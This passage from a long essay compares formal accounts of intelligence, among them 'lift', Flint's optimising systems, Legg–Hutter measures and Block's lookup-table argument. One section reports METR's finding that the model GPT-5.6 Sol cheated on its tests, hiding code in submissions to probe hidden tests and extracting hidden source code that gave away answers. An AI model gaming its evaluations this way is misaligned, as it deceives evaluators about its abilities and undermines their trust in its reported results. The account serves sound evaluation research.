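One solution is to keep the backup out of the baseline. Wolpert and Tumer did something similar when they held the other programs' states fixed while varying one program's choice. If Shin stays in his chair whatever happens, random moves almost never win, and Filan's lift is large. But the analyst then has to choose to keep Shin still in the Go player's baseline while letting the river flow in the tug's, and nothing in the formula justifies treating them differently.

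A commenter on Filan's post is less sure that the negative score is a mistake. If Filan's only goal were for his side to win, he should have given up his seat to Shin, so by that standard he is doing badly. He scores well on a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. The commenter recognizes the danger that we could then describe anyone as very good at achieving whatever they happen to do. The usual remedy is to allow only goals that are simple to describe.

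That still leaves people who are mistaken about their situation, as Filan is about Shin. In the commenter's example, a woman has lived all her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Judged by her effect on the world, she is very good at destroying paintings.

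Chattopadhyay partly answers this, because his potential lift depends on the system's own simulation of the world. In Filan's simulation there is no Shin, and his moves raise the chance of winning from almost nothing to 70 per cent. In the woman's simulation, the button produces paintings. Chattopadhyay says that zero realised lift does not mean a system lacks intelligence, only that it has not changed the probabilities at that level. But to use this answer, an analyst must find out what the system believes, which the commenter considers the core of the problem.

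### Flint's way out

Alex Flint avoids the question of what would happen without the system. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes everything involved, so a tug, its raft and the river would count as one system.

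Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) from it, which moves *x*² towards 2. From a guess of 1, the next value is 1.004, and the values slowly rise to 1.414. If someone changes the number to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the values slowly fall back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

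The basin excludes some starting guesses. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414 instead, and a guess of 0 leaves the program stuck at 0, although Flint describes the basin as containing every number that the computer can represent.

A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back up the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

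This definition handles the bottle cap well. The cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that gets out, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint excludes the cap for the same reason he excludes a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but has no tendency to reassemble itself.

Flint says we shouldn't ask whether the liver is an optimiser. A person earning money, together with the economy around them, is an optimising system, and the liver is one of the parts that system needs. He compares asking which part is doing the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

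Filan thinks that Flint's definition also gives the right answer about the Go game, at least against a weaker opponent. The room with both players in it does tend towards a win for Filan's side even if someone removes Filan, but that is because of Shin. The definition correctly describes the room but doesn't show how much Filan contributes, which is what someone measuring his intelligence wants to know. Lift at least gives an answer for one system at a time.

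The definition also includes many things that most people wouldn't call intelligent. Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and recovers from a push. He also counts a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree, so these cases fit his definition. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can get the ball past a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

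In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer argues that the definition is just that of an *attractor*, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems, and that it leaves out learning. Flint acknowledges that the definition is very close to that of an attractor. The reviewer points out that pandemics and runaway global warming would also count, since each tends towards an outcome. An agent, by contrast, can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

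A related weakness is that Flint's definition has no valid set. A robot bumping around at random in a maze with its exits shut will eventually fall into the drain, from almost any starting point and despite occasional nudges. Under this definition, the robot and the maze form an optimising system whose target is the drain.

The definition also leaves the analyst to decide which disturbances matter, how small the target must be and how long to wait. Flint suggests setting a time limit, because every physical system eventually runs out of power and decays. The use of disturbances is still worth adopting. For example, an analyst could measure a robot's lift from many starting points while moving the walls around, which would distinguish a robot that navigates from one that has memorised a single route.

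### Does "valid" just mean "successful"?

What counts as valid varies widely, from physical possibility for a gas to staying alive for a cell. For a computer program, Chattopadhyay allows validity to mean passing tests, and he also lists functional success and relevance to the task. Some of these criteria are kinds of success. If the target is "the code passes its tests", then P is the pass rate, and lift is that rate compared with a baseline. A critic could fairly object that Chattopadhyay criticises other definitions for relying on task success but allows it in his own as a form of validity.

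One way to defend him is to treat validity as a set of rules instead of a goal. In chess, every legal game would be valid, whoever wins. This keeps task success out of the definition of validity, but lift has little to do with playing well. Suppose the baseline puts pieces on squares at random, and one such move in 100 is legal. Twenty legal moves in a row then have a baseline probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A program that picks at random among the legal moves always makes 20 legal moves, so its lift is about 10⁴⁰, even though it plays terribly. To give good players higher scores, the analyst has to include winning in the target.

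Physics has the same difficulty. Everything a gas does is physically possible, so requiring validity excludes nothing, and the analyst still has to choose a target such as "the fast molecules end up on the left". In medicine, a bacterium that survives an antibiotic counts as a success if "valid" means that the bacterium lives, but as a failure if it means that the patient recovers.

The critic is therefore right that a path-based account takes its standard of success from outside the theory. But it still differs from a behavioural account, because it also compares the success rate with a baseline.

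### When cheating counts as success

In practice, changing what counts as success can change a score enormously. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that tests AI models, found this when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

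METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

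| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The rows describe the same model behaviour and differ only in the rule for what counts as success. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

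A time horizon is a behavioural measure, but lift would have the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, succeeding honestly in 20 attempts, cheating in 50 and failing in 30, and the baseline chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Its lift is 199 if cheating counts as failure, 399 if the analyst discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 699 if cheating counts as success. Using tests to define validity, as Chattopadhyay suggests, doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that steals the answer passes the tests.

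It isn't obvious that cheating should count against a model's intelligence, because finding the hidden source code takes skill and random behaviour would rarely find it. Someone deciding whether to trust Sol with real software should count the cheating as failure, but someone asking what Sol can bring about has a reason to count it as success.

### Drawing the target after the shot

The analyst also has to choose a target, and the result means little if they choose it after seeing what happened. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, ran into this problem in the 1990s when he proposed that living things show *specified complexity*, which means roughly that they are extremely improbable by chance and fit a pattern that we can describe independently. He measured the improbability as −log₂ of the event's probability under a chance hypothesis, which equals log₂(lift + 1) for a system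 that always hits its target. His two conditions resemble "rare" and "valid".

Dembski argued that chance and natural laws cannot produce specified complexity, and that the bacterial flagellum, a tail that some bacteria use to swim, must therefore have a designer. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit found significant errors in the argument and concluded that there was no reason to accept it.

The similarity doesn't discredit lift, since Chattopadhyay isn't arguing for a designer. But the criticism of Dembski shows that a small probability counts only against the process it was calculated for. Suppose a structure needs 20 parts, and each part has an even chance of turning up in each round. If all 20 have to turn up in the same round, the chance is about one in a million, rising to about one in 100,000 over ten rounds. If the process keeps each part once it has turned up, the chance of having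 all 20 after ten rounds is 98 per cent. Real evolution is far more complicated, but it also keeps useful changes.

Dembski's method was to eliminate chance. On the website Metanexus, he described his patterns as a generalisation of the statistician Ronald Fisher's rejection regions, which are sets of outcomes so improbable under a hypothesis that we should reject it if one of them occurs. In *How Not to Detect Design*, a review of Dembski's book, the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober rejected this method and held that we should compare rival hypotheses. *Critical Notice*, a review of a later book by Sober, gives his general principle that we can test a theory only against one or more rivals.

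Dembski replied in Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design?* that people who compare hypotheses also have to decide which event to calculate probabilities for, so they need patterns too. This is a fair point if one hypothesis is only that "someone designed it", because that doesn't assign a probability to any particular outcome. It is much less of a problem when both hypotheses do assign probabilities to outcomes. In the larger maze, the robot leaves by the hatch with probability 0.08 if its program is on and 0.0004 if it is off, so seeing it leave that way favours "on" by 200 to one without anyone having to choose a pattern.

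Lift has the advantage here because it compares two distributions. But it uses only one baseline, and a third explanation may be better than either. If the floor slopes down to the hatch and the analyst hasn't noticed, the robot will have a huge lift even with its program off.

Lift also gives some protection against choosing the target afterwards, because it depends on how probable the target is for the system being measured. If an unsteered robot picks at random among three ways at each of fifteen junctions, whichever route it takes had a probability of about 1 in 14 million. An analyst could declare that route the target and claim a lift of 14 million. The true lift is 0, and more runs would show that the robot almost never takes that route again. This check isn't available for something that happened only once, such as the history of life on Earth.

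A milder version of this criticism applies to Chattopadhyay's estimate for human prose. He gets his figure of ten million outstanding sentences by multiplying about 2,000 great works by 5,000 sentences each, so it leaves out every outstanding sentence that nobody has written yet. He varies the figure from one million to 100 million, which changes the human lift from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹³. But the true number of outstanding sentences could lie far outside that range. If one interpretable sentence in a million were outstanding, the lift of an expert who always wrote such sentences would be only about a million.

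### Are the choices a defect?

Chattopadhyay describes the choices of baseline, validity criterion, level of description and resolution as "the conditions under which the measurement is meaningful", not as a defect of his framework. This view is reasonable because many good measurements depend on a reference point. A mountain's height depends on whether one measures from sea level or from the mountain's base, but that doesn't make the height a matter of opinion.

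But geographers agree on sea level, and they can easily convert a height from one reference point to another. We can convert lift between two baselines using just the two values of δ, but only if the target stays the same, because we can't work out a system's chance of hitting one target from its chance of hitting another.

His defenders can also point out that behavioural definitions depend on choices. Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable environment, so nobody has to choose which ones to include, but the environments' weights depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter knew. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* how badly this choice can skew the measure by constructing, for any environment, a reference machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

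On the new machine, the one-digit program "1" runs the favoured environment, which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Programs for all other environments must start with a long string of zeros, so their weights are tiny. This can reverse the result of the two guessing games described earlier, where the learner beat the stubborn agent by 0.075 to 0.0625 with a 3-bit program for the coin game and a 5-bit program for the alternating game. If the coin game's program is instead "1", and ten zeros are added to the front of the alternating game's program to make it 15 bits long, the stubborn agent wins by 0.25 to about 0.20002.

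Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further, even though Hutter had helped to invent the measure. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI makes its decisions using its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter built a machine that gives a large weight to an environment in which everything goes normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine keeps to the policy because the risk of losing all future reward is too great, unless the policy's expected reward is already close to zero.

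This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a normal machine determines the score. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to rule them out. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require that the new machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with little extra code, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Even a bad machine can satisfy this requirement in one direction. If the threshold for "close to nothing" is 1/1,000, the machine used for Leike and Hutter's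 fearful AIXI needs only ten extra bits to run a normal machine's programs.

The problem is milder for prediction and compression. A different reference machine changes the length of a text's shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which may be large but doesn't grow with the length of the text. The number of extra mistakes in predicting a sequence is similarly limited. The problem can be worse for an agent that acts, because a bad initial assumption may stop it from ever exploring enough to discover the error.

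Even with an ordinary reference machine, the weights heavily favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest determine almost the entire score. Hibbard questions whether simple environments should count for more at all. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs here serve as questions, and longer ones tend to be harder.

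Treating all environments alike doesn't avoid the choice either. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. In such a collection, the past gives no information about the future, so learning doesn't help. Similarly, if the analyst counts every outcome instead of choosing a target, δ and P are both 1, so every system has a lift of 0.

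Both kinds of definition require someone to decide what matters. Legg and Hutter need to choose a reference machine only once, for all agents, while Chattopadhyay needs a new baseline and valid set for each domain, which gives an analyst many more chances to pick ones that make a system look intelligent. But a baseline is easier to check. Anyone can switch off the steering program and count how often the robot gets out, whereas no experiment can show which reference machine is the right one.

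Analysts can also reduce the problem by fixing the target before the runs begin and calculating the lift with several baselines. If one tug has a higher lift than another with every baseline, the choice hardly matters for that comparison. Otherwise, readers need to know that the ranking depends on the baseline. METR did much the same for Sol when it published three time horizons, explained how it had treated cheating in each, and warned readers not to rely on any of them.

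## Does a large effect on outcomes require a model of oneself?

A ramp or a bottle cap can have a high lift, so lift alone doesn't identify intelligence. Chattopadhyay argues that high lift nevertheless depends on a kind of internal model he calls *recursive self-simulation*. He supports this with two short theorems, which are correct but prove much less than he claims.

### A simulation that contains the simulator

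A robot planning its way out of a maze has to predict its own moves as well as the maze, since those moves are part of every trajectory. Chattopadhyay argues that any system is part of the world it models, so a general enough model must also represent the system's own state, memory, uncertainty and possible actions. The system then has a model of its model, which it can model in turn.

At the lowest level, the robot might have a map of the maze. At the next level, it represents the map itself, including the fact that the map is blank beyond the tunnel and that going to look would fill it in. If there are other agents in the maze, the robot may also need to represent what they expect it to do. It then compares its possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted results.

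This is a reasonable description of a good planner. It is harder to show that anything with a high lift must work this way.

### The bound on lift

Both theorems depend on *fidelity*, written Φ, which is the share of the rare-valid set that the simulation identifies as possible targets:

Φ = baseline probability of the identified part ÷ baseline probability of the whole set

In the larger maze, the rare-valid set contained the tunnel, with a baseline probability of 0.0006, and the hatch, with 0.0004. A simulation that identifies both exits has a fidelity of 1, and one that identifies only the tunnel has a fidelity of 0.6.

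The first theorem makes two assumptions. The system makes each identified trajectory at most α times as likely as it was, and it doesn't make any unidentified trajectory in the set more likely. The proof has four steps:

1. The identified part starts with probability Φδ, so it ends with at most αΦδ.
2. The unidentified part starts with (1 − Φ)δ and can't rise, so it ends with at most (1 − Φ)δ.
3. The whole set therefore has a probability P of at most αΦδ + (1 − Φ)δ, which equals δ + (α − 1)Φδ.
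4. Subtracting δ and dividing by δ gives lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ.

Suppose α is 101, Φ is 0.3 and δ is 0.001. The identified part can rise from 0.0003 to 0.0303, and the rest stays at 0.0007 or less. The total is at most 0.031, so the lift is at most 30. With perfect fidelity, the limit would be 100.

The same inequality gives a minimum fidelity of lift/(α − 1). A lift of 30 requires a fidelity of at least 0.3 if α is 101, but only 0.01 if α is 3,001. A robot that knows about the hatch but not the tunnel has a fidelity of 0.4. If it always reaches the hatch, it makes that exit 2,500 times as likely and achieves the maximum lift of 999. High lift therefore requires high fidelity only if the system's power to change probabilities is limited. Chattopadhyay acknowledges this by saying that fidelity must be high "relative to the available amplification budget".

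The second theorem is a partial converse. It assumes that the simulation contains a policy that makes every identified trajectory at least α times as likely and every unidentified one at least β times as likely. Then

lift ≥ αΦ + β(1 − Φ) − 1

If α is 101, the simulation misses 10 per cent of the set and β is 0, the lift is at least 101 × 0.9 − 1 = 89.9. Perfect fidelity would guarantee 100, so a few misses lower the guaranteed lift only slightly. But the theorem assumes that an effective policy exists, and a prisoner, for example, can know about every way out of a prison and be unable to use any of them. Finding an effective policy may be the hardest part.

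### What the proofs leave out

The first theorem depends heavily on the assumption that unidentified trajectories don't become more likely. If they can't, any lift obviously has to come from the identified ones. Real systems needn't satisfy this assumption. A robot that simply turns left whenever it can has no map and identifies no exits, but in some mazes it will reach the hatch far more often than a robot that bumps around at random. If unidentified trajectories can become up to γ times as likely, the bound becomes

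lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ + (γ − 1)(1 − Φ)

With γ = 101, a system with a fidelity of 0 could have a lift of 100.

Both theorems also concern potential lift, which a system calculates by simulating the baseline, the valid set and the effects of the policy. A robot with a wrong map can therefore have perfect fidelity if it identifies every exit on the map, including any that don't exist. The same algebra works for real probabilities, but then someone has to check that the system doesn't make unidentified trajectories more likely in reality, and the left-turning robot would fail that check.

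Marking invalid trajectories as targets doesn't reduce fidelity either. A simulation that marks every trajectory as a target has a fidelity of 1 because it misses no targets. In machine learning terms, fidelity measures recall but not precision.

Neither proof uses self-reference. The identified part can be any portion of the rare-valid set, including a list of exits taped to the robot. The algebra would be the same if the simulation left out the robot. The case for *self*-simulation therefore depends on the informal argument that a planner must represent its own actions. This is plausible, but representing actions requires much less than Chattopadhyay describes. A simple chess program can consider taking a bishop with its knight without representing its own memory, uncertainty or method of search.

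### Can something with no model score highly?

The ramp shows that a fixed mechanism can have a high realised lift without any model. Chattopadhyay himself gives a "narrow fixed-feedback controller" a lift of between 1 and 99 by assuming that it makes its target between 2 and 100 times as likely. He doesn't check whether the controller simulates anything.

He could reply that intelligence requires both a self-model and lift. His conclusion supports this reading. It describes an intelligent system as one that models a world containing itself, evaluates possible futures and makes rare valid ones more likely. The ramp doesn't meet this definition. But lift alone would then no longer measure intelligence, and someone would have to examine a system's internals to know whether its score indicated intelligence.

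Another possible reply is that the ramp's effect on outcomes should be credited to its builder, who had to imagine where robots would wander. This reply also works for the bottle cap, but less well for the liver, because natural selection produced livers without simulating anything.

The most promising reply is to limit the claim to flexible systems. If someone moves the hatch, the ramp will lead to a blank wall, but a robot with a good model can work out a new route. Chattopadhyay says that self-simulation should help "in flexible settings", though his theorems don't require a system to handle more than one target. Other researchers have proved results about systems that must handle many targets.

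### The cost of aiming at the wrong future

Because fidelity ignores false positives, Chattopadhyay accounts for them separately. He considers a system that identifies all the rare valid trajectories, wrongly includes some invalid ones with a total baseline probability of *e*, and makes everything it has identified α times as likely. He then charges an entropy cost for correcting or erasing the errors. This draws on Landauer's principle, according to which erasing information has a minimum cost in entropy. The average cost per run, in units of Boltzmann's constant *k*, is

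α · e · ln(1/e)

Suppose the robot's map again shows the drain as an exit, and the drain's baseline probability is 0.001. If α is 200, the robot leaves by the tunnel or the hatch in 20 per cent of runs and gets stuck in the drain in another 20 per cent. The loss is 0.2 × ln 1,000, or 1.38*k*, per run.

This figure depends on an assumed protocol that weights errors by how rare they were in the baseline. An alternative in Chattopadhyay's appendix instead uses how often they happen while the system is acting. That gives 0.2 × ln 5, or 0.32*k*, less than a quarter of the first figure for the same robot making the same mistakes.

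Neither amount of entropy affects the robot's lift, which is 199 in both cases. Both amounts are also tiny, since 1.38*k* corresponds to less than 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat at room temperature. They might matter for a device that sorts molecules, but when a robot is driven into a drain, the main problem is having to retrieve it.

A system can also miss valid trajectories. If the map shows the tunnel and the drain but not the hatch, the same α of 200 gives a lift of only about 119. The hatch becomes less likely than before, because the probability that the robot adds to its targets must come from other trajectories.

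Chattopadhyay hypothesises that a better model will make fewer of these mistakes, but he doesn't claim that it always will. A model can predict almost everything accurately and still misjudge rare trajectories, because they contribute little to its average error. He gives one case in which improvement is certain to help. Suppose the system scores each rare trajectory for validity with a pass mark of 50, and no true score lies between 40 and 60. Once its scoring errors are all smaller than 10, it will have no false positives.

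### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove it, and concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what Conant and Ashby claimed.

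In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees if its heater runs on cold days and stays off on mild ones. If the controller fails to turn on the heater on one cold day in ten, the greenhouse drops to 5 degrees on 5 per cent of all days. The entropy of its temperature is then about 0.29 bits, compared with 0 if the controller never fails.

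The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes acts differently in the same state and gets different outcomes, it can reduce the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same, so always choosing one of those actions would work equally well. The simplest optimal regulator thus follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

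This is a very weak sense of "model", since the rule could assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. John Wentworth, who criticised the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that it may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, though they consider them needlessly complex. Low entropy also isn't always desirable, since a greenhouse that freezes every day has an entropy of 0. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on world models, says that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

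In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator, at least for systems that change in discrete steps and without randomness. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

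Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 19. When the heater is on, an observer can treat the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. When the heater is off, the belief is that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees. These beliefs change consistently with the thermostat's readings, and they are always true if the first one is.

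The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief can never change. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They also hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. This account resolves the puzzle about ramps only by making models so easy to attribute that having one shows little about intelligence. It also doesn't support self-simulation, because the model is always of the environment, even when an organism is regulating its own body temperature.

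### Adapting to changes

We can draw stronger conclusions about a system only if it does well in more than one situation. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that must keep making good decisions after something in their environment changes. For example, a forecaster who relies on a barometer will do well until somebody jams the needle. To keep forecasting well when told the needle is stuck, the forecaster needs to know that the weather moves the needle, not the other way round.

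They prove that for almost all tasks that meet their conditions, an outsider could reconstruct the causal relations from the decisions of an agent that decided optimally after every such change. The outsider would mix changes in different proportions and find where the decision switches. For example, suppose an experimenter makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If an agent that guesses the more likely outcome switches from "dry" to "rain" when *q* reaches 0.375, the natural chance of rain must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

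If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

However, their theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as guessing whether it will rain. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to the systems that lift is meant to measure, which change the course of events.

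### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover agents that act on their environment. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and can be instructed to complete a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or any one of several such sequences. For every instruction, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *f*) times the best possible chance, where *f* is its maximum failure rate.

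They prove that an outsider could then use the agent's choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The outsider gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the robot pushes it. Over ten pushes, an optimal robot would bet on "more than six openings" rather than "six or fewer", and on "seven or fewer" rather than "more than seven". These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74.

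If the true probability of a transition is *p*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

For an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, this gives:

| True probability, p | Sub-goals, n | Largest error | Error as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.0105 | 2.1% |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.0067 | 670% |
| 0.001 | 5,001 | 0.00067 | 67% |

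The agent therefore needs an accurate model to achieve long sequences of goals, but it may know very little about rare transitions. This matters for a path-based account, which mainly deals with rare outcomes. It isn't always a problem, though, because a rare trajectory may consist entirely of common transitions. For example, the route to the hatch might be a long series of ordinary turns.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate goals can make the best choice at every step without a model of the world's transition probabilities. Its choices can all be optimal and still reveal nothing about those probabilities.

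They also tested the method on simulated agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act randomly, or have a narrower range of goals. An outsider can recover only a less accurate model from agents that act randomly.

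These results are much better evidence for internal models than the bound on lift, because they start from what an agent can do and don't assume that it has a simulation. But they show only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses this model to plan.

They also measure success against the best possible result instead of a baseline, so a system with a very large lift may do badly by their standard if it still rarely succeeds. If its chance of success is only a thousandth of the best possible, it needs sequences about 900 times as long to guarantee the same accuracy as an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate. A high lift on a single target, like the ramp's, doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

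The recovered model describes the effects of the agent's actions, not necessarily the agent itself. It can include parts of the agent if they belong to the state of the environment. Suppose a robot's battery level is part of the state and the robot can recharge. The robot would need a model of how fast its battery runs down to do well when told to reach either the hatch or the charger and then carry out a long list of further tasks. That is a model of part of itself, but far from the model of its own modelling that Chattopadhyay describes.

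## Can either account tell understanding from a lookup table?

An agent's choices can contain all the information in a model of the world without showing that the agent uses one. In 1981 Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that converses exactly as an intelligent person would, yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, a definition of intelligence based only on behaviour must be wrong, and one based only on the probabilities of outward events may be wrong too.

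### Aunt Bertha's conversations

Block's machine answers from a list. A large team of programmers first writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

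When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A simpler version stores a tree, with one reply to each possible remark and a new branch for everything the judge might say next.

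Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956, before Block's paper, according to Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Pruss (2024) points out that the argument only requires there to be a fact about what Aunt Bertha would say at each point, not that programmers could predict it. A machine containing those answers is then possible, even if nobody could build it.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might say, so its success isn't a fluke. It therefore meets a more careful definition than "passes the test", one that Block constructed to avoid the usual objections to behaviourism. On this definition, conversational intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Paralysed people have that capacity even though they can't use it, and so do clever people who pretend to be stupid.

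Block argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its replies. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own ability. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would count the resulting intelligence as the machine's own.

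The argument doesn't depend on the programmers either. Block thinks that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would involve. But he thinks we can reject a behavioural definition of intelligence without having a better one, just as we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips. He also allows that Martians could be intelligent while thinking in a completely different way from us. He rules out only some ways of producing replies, including looking them up.

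### How big would the table be?

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

The tree is smaller because only the judge's remarks need separate branches. It still has 10⁷⁵ branches after five remarks and 10⁹⁰ after six, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a billion remarks made sense, the branches would outnumber the atoms by the ninth remark.

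The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a test such a machine could pass if physics were the only limit. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that speech carries about five bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second. A conversation of *t* seconds then has about 2^(16.7*t*) possible versions, so a store that holds B bits can cover at most

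t = log₂(B) / 16.7 seconds

Each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times as big. For his most generous estimates, Shieber assumes that every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, can store one bit.

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As big as the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, but signals need time to cross the store and return | 26.9 seconds |
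| Same density, the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

These limits hardly depend on the size of the universe, since making its radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. A table covering five-minute conversations at the same rate would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries, so the language models in Jones and Bergen's study weren't looking up whole conversations.

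Physics rules out only the pure table, though. Block suggests that a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. It is much harder to tell whether that would work in a long test with a determined judge, and calculating the storage required would not settle it.

Block's main answer to the size objection is that his machine doesn't have to be buildable. If someone claims that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then a single conceivable case of that capacity without intelligence refutes the claim. Insisting on a test of unlimited length doesn't help either, because no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

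### Can a test demand compactness?

Another option is to change the definition to exclude the table. In his 2007 paper, Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. He considers a definition that requires sensible replies "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence", which effectively bans memorising the answers. David Dowe and Alan Hájek similarly proposed adding a demand for compression to the Turing test in the 1990s. The Hutter Prize's rule on program size serves a similar purpose.

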